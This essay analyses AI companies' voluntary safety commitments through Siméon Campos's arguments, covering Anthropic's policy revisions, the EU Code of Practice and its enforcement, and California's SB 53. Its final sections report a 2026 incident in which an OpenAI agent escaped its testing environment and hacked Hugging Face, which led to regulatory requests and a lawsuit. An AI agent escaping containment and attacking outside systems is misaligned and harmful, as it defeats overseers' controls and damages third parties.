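Campos thinks AI companies in general, like xAI, aren't against safety but put other work first. "It's just safety is not a priority," he said in the August 2025 talk. A company has a limited number of engineers, and if breaking a promise has no consequences, it keeps assigning them to work that brings in users or improves the next model instead of the work it promised. A law penalizes neglect and so makes the promised work a higher priority, which Campos called one of the strengths of regulation.

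He had been harsher in 2023. In forum comments on that year's debate, again writing as simeon_c, he said AI labs are "definitely not allies" on thorough risk assessment, because an honest assessment would probably show that they should stop. He thought asking them kindly was "pretty doomed" and wanted advocates to gain bargaining power through policy or the threat of bad publicity.

The two views suggest different remedies. If safety is merely a low priority, a modest penalty might get reports published on time. If an honest report could stop a release, companies will resist writing one, and a regulator must be able to check what they write.

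### The evidence for the priority argument

Campos's most direct evidence comes from conversations with company staff, where he was surprised to learn that the EU Code of Practice was "way higher in the priority list" than voluntary commitments such as those from Seoul. The 2025 Code helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU AI Act. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but the Act is binding, and Campos thinks they care because they want to sell in Europe.

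This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. He didn't say how many people he had spoken to or where they worked, and outsiders can't check the conversations. The Code was also new that summer, so people would have been thinking about it anyway. SaferAI works on risk modelling and risk estimation, which the Code requires, so Campos has a professional interest in companies taking it seriously.

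He also cited another promise from the White House commitments, to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses in AI models. Campos recalled that all the signatories set up an email address for such reports, and that someone later tested the addresses. Some companies replied, he said, but almost none fixed the problem.

He was probably thinking of *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, whose author reviewed companies' reporting processes as of February 2024 and sent in test reports. A company that listed a contact email and answered its messages would have ranked in the top five, so most companies did worse than the basic service Campos remembered. But Nvidia and Google, one of the White House signatories, got perfect scores. The main findings cover whether an outsider can reach a company and get an answer, not whether the company then fixes anything, so Campos's claim about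 fixes rests on his memory.

Another finding supports his argument better than the one he cited. The tester found every company's press contact within minutes and concluded that companies can maintain a working inbox when they have a stronger commercial reason to.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can also change a voluntary promise before having to keep it. Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first Anthropic model to need the company's ASL-3 protections, which it reserves for models that pose substantial risk. These include security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a revision on 14 May, eight days before the release, though Campos put the gap at ten days.

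Campos says the revised standard no longer covered insider threats. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) describes a narrower change, in which Anthropic stopped requiring protection against theft by employees who already had access to "systems that process model weights". Even that change mattered, because those employees are probably the best placed to steal a model.

Campos said, second-hand, that Anthropic's official reason was that it had updated its view of the risk and now thought resisting outside attackers was enough for models at this level. He accepted that this might be part of the truth, but suspected that Anthropic had also discovered it wasn't ready, because guarding against insiders means assuming that any employee may be compromised, which is slow and painful.

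Even so, he preferred changing the commitment to breaking it, and called Anthropic's wish not to violate it "very honorable". But he disliked the company's explanation and wanted it to admit that the work had been harder than it expected. He was blunter with TIME, calling the episode "very bad process". Anthropic did not immediately respond to the magazine.

His suspicion rests on timing, which is weak evidence of motive, since a company might naturally re-examine a standard just before first applying it. But his argument holds even if he is wrong about the motive, because Anthropic could lower the standard without anyone else's agreement.

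The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had already dropped another promise in October 2024. The company had promised in 2023 to define detailed warning-sign tests for the next level, ASL-4, before its models reached ASL-3, but it had not defined them when Opus 4 came out.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this its most significant update yet and note that the old version included a commitment to pause development under certain conditions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite from inside Anthropic, says some people will probably be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but replies that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but it also means that Anthropic's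 strictest promises depended partly on how its rivals behaved.

### The 2023 essay and the replies to it

Campos had warned about such escape clauses in his October 2023 essay on company safety frameworks. He called them "white knight" clauses, which let a company that considers itself responsible keep going despite the danger so that less careful rivals don't get ahead. He objected that every company considers itself responsible. He thought Anthropic had included only a weakened version, but he still didn't think a company should decide whether to increase catastrophic risk for everyone.

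More broadly, Campos complained that companies could make weak commitments within a framework that sounded strong. Anthropic called its policy "responsible scaling", and the policy's supporters could answer criticism of its text by describing how ambitious such a policy might become. Campos asked for evidence that any industry had improved a framework that much within five years. He wrote that aviation had done so only over decades and after many crashes.

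He therefore proposed renaming these policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Each would open by stating that a single company had adopted it during a race, that nobody could show it was sufficient, and that governments should not adopt it as public policy. It would also point to a separate document describing the rules that would be sufficient.

Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and the new version has a section of recommendations for the whole industry, though it keeps the old name.

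Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was helping to refine these policies, defended them in the same debate. He thought a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, because clear signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe and the policy would require the company to act on them. Publishing the policies would also give outsiders something specific to criticise.

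Christiano agreed with Campos on much of this. He wrote that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation, that companies were unlikely to adopt them universally, and that "responsible scaling" might be the wrong name. He also noted that Anthropic could change its policy just by publishing the change and getting its board's approval, and he wanted independent oversight of the process. Campos complained about the same weakness in 2025.

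Christiano and Campos disagreed about whether voluntary policies make good regulation more likely. Christiano expected that they would, and said he would have significant reservations about them otherwise. Campos feared that politicians would adopt the weak version because it seemed to make safety free, and then never revise it. He argued that this had happened with Europe's cookie banners, which annoyed everyone but had gone unchanged for seven years.

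Peter Wildeford makes a fuller case for starting with voluntary practice in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. He argues that regulators find it hard to write good rules for a technology they barely understand, and that it is safer to put a practice into law after companies have tried it. Airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations before American regulators made such standards compulsory. Common practice can also matter in court, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do.

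But Wildeford doubts there will be enough time for this with AI. He also gives a reason for broken promises that Campos leaves out of his argument about priorities. Even a company that ranks safety highly may cut corners if it expects its rivals to do so, and a law that binds all of them removes that pressure.

Events in Europe since 2023 support Christiano and Wildeford on this point. The Code requires each company to have a "safety and security framework", which Campos describes as the equivalent of the companies' own safety frameworks. Its drafters took a voluntary practice, added much of the risk management that Campos had found missing, and finished within two years of Anthropic's first policy. Campos had feared that governments would settle for the weak version, which did not happen in Europe, but he was right that getting the stronger one would take government intervention.

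### What the Code requires in a model report

Under the Code's safety chapter, a company must give the EU's AI Office a model report, which Campos describes as basically a system card, before or at the time of release. Campos listed several things it should contain:

- a specification of how the model should behave, and towards whom
- a detailed justification that the remaining risk is acceptable
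- the company's safety and security measures, with reasons to think they achieve their goals
- a small random sample of inputs and outputs from the company's tests, plus any notable ones
- reports from outside evaluators

He especially liked the random sample. Five or so examples reveal few trade secrets, but they let an official see whether a test was reasonable. A company could cheat by choosing its best examples. Campos had no technical answer to that and said only that large companies break the law less often than people expect.

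The Code also requires companies to estimate risk, at least as a range. For example, Campos said, a company might state that with given safeguards, the chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people is between 1% and 10%. He had wanted similar figures from AI companies since 2023. He said that no company was publishing such estimates, because they would look bad.

The EU rules would also have reduced disputes over which models need a report, because they set a fixed threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training, about the scale of GPT-4. A company that shows its largest model is safe has much less to do for smaller models with similar safeguards.

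But the report goes to the AI Office. Campos conceded that the public might get only a summary, probably without the risk estimates, and that it was unclear whether the summary would include the outside evaluators' views. The Code deals better with late testing than with late publication. If it had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to finish its report by launch day, but the public might still have waited weeks to read any of it.

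Campos also conceded that whistleblower protection, included in the first three drafts of the Code, was missing from the fourth. He guessed that one of the biggest companies had pushed for its removal, but said he wasn't sure. He doubted that the EU alone could get the worst companies to manage risk well, because he thought they would do the minimum they could get away with. He was more hopeful that the Code would improve practice among the better companies.

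### What the AI Office has done

In August 2025 Campos guessed that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the Code's commitments by mid-2026, and expected a "significant effect" by then. He also said, wrongly, that enforcement for new models had in principle started on 2 August 2025. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the companies' duties began on that date, but the Commission could not demand documents, inspect models or impose fines until 2 August 2026.

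As of mid-2026, the AI Office could not yet compel anyone. Reporting had improved in some respects. Google was publishing a card for each main Gemini model, and xAI had begun to publish cards too. But California's law had also taken effect, and critics had kept up the pressure, so it is hard to say how much the Code contributed. Outsiders can't check the 75% figure either, because the model reports are not public.

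The AI Office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Companies must answer, and one that ignores a second request risks a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the Act itself is 3% of annual turnover.

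These requests followed a summer of security incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient. This supports Campos's argument slightly, because a regulator with legal powers could ask for more when voluntary disclosure was inadequate. However, legal experts dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

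In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no fine, nor any action over a late model report. Campos had expected the AI Office to escalate gradually, and thought it might fine a company that held out, such as Meta, within a year to eighteen months of his talk, a period that ends in February 2027. So far the record fits his expectation of slow enforcement better than his hope for significant effects by mid-2026.

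### California's transparency law

At the end of his talk, Campos said that other jurisdictions, including the US, could add what the Code lacked: whistleblower protection and more specific public disclosure. California did both six weeks later. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and extends whistleblower protections.

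SB 53 also sets a deadline, which the White House and Seoul texts did not. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it deploys a frontier model. A 22-day wait like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's first card would be hard to defend under that rule. Some of the required contents are basic, such as the model's release date, so a report published on time could still contain little detail.

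California's main action against a frontier developer so far concerns the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

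Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

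None of these accusations is that OpenAI released a model without a report, so the suit doesn't show how California would treat a company that did. But it somewhat supports Wildeford's point about the courts. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) lists deceptive safety claims among the accusations, which suggests that a company can be sued over its public statements about safety even when no law required it to make them.
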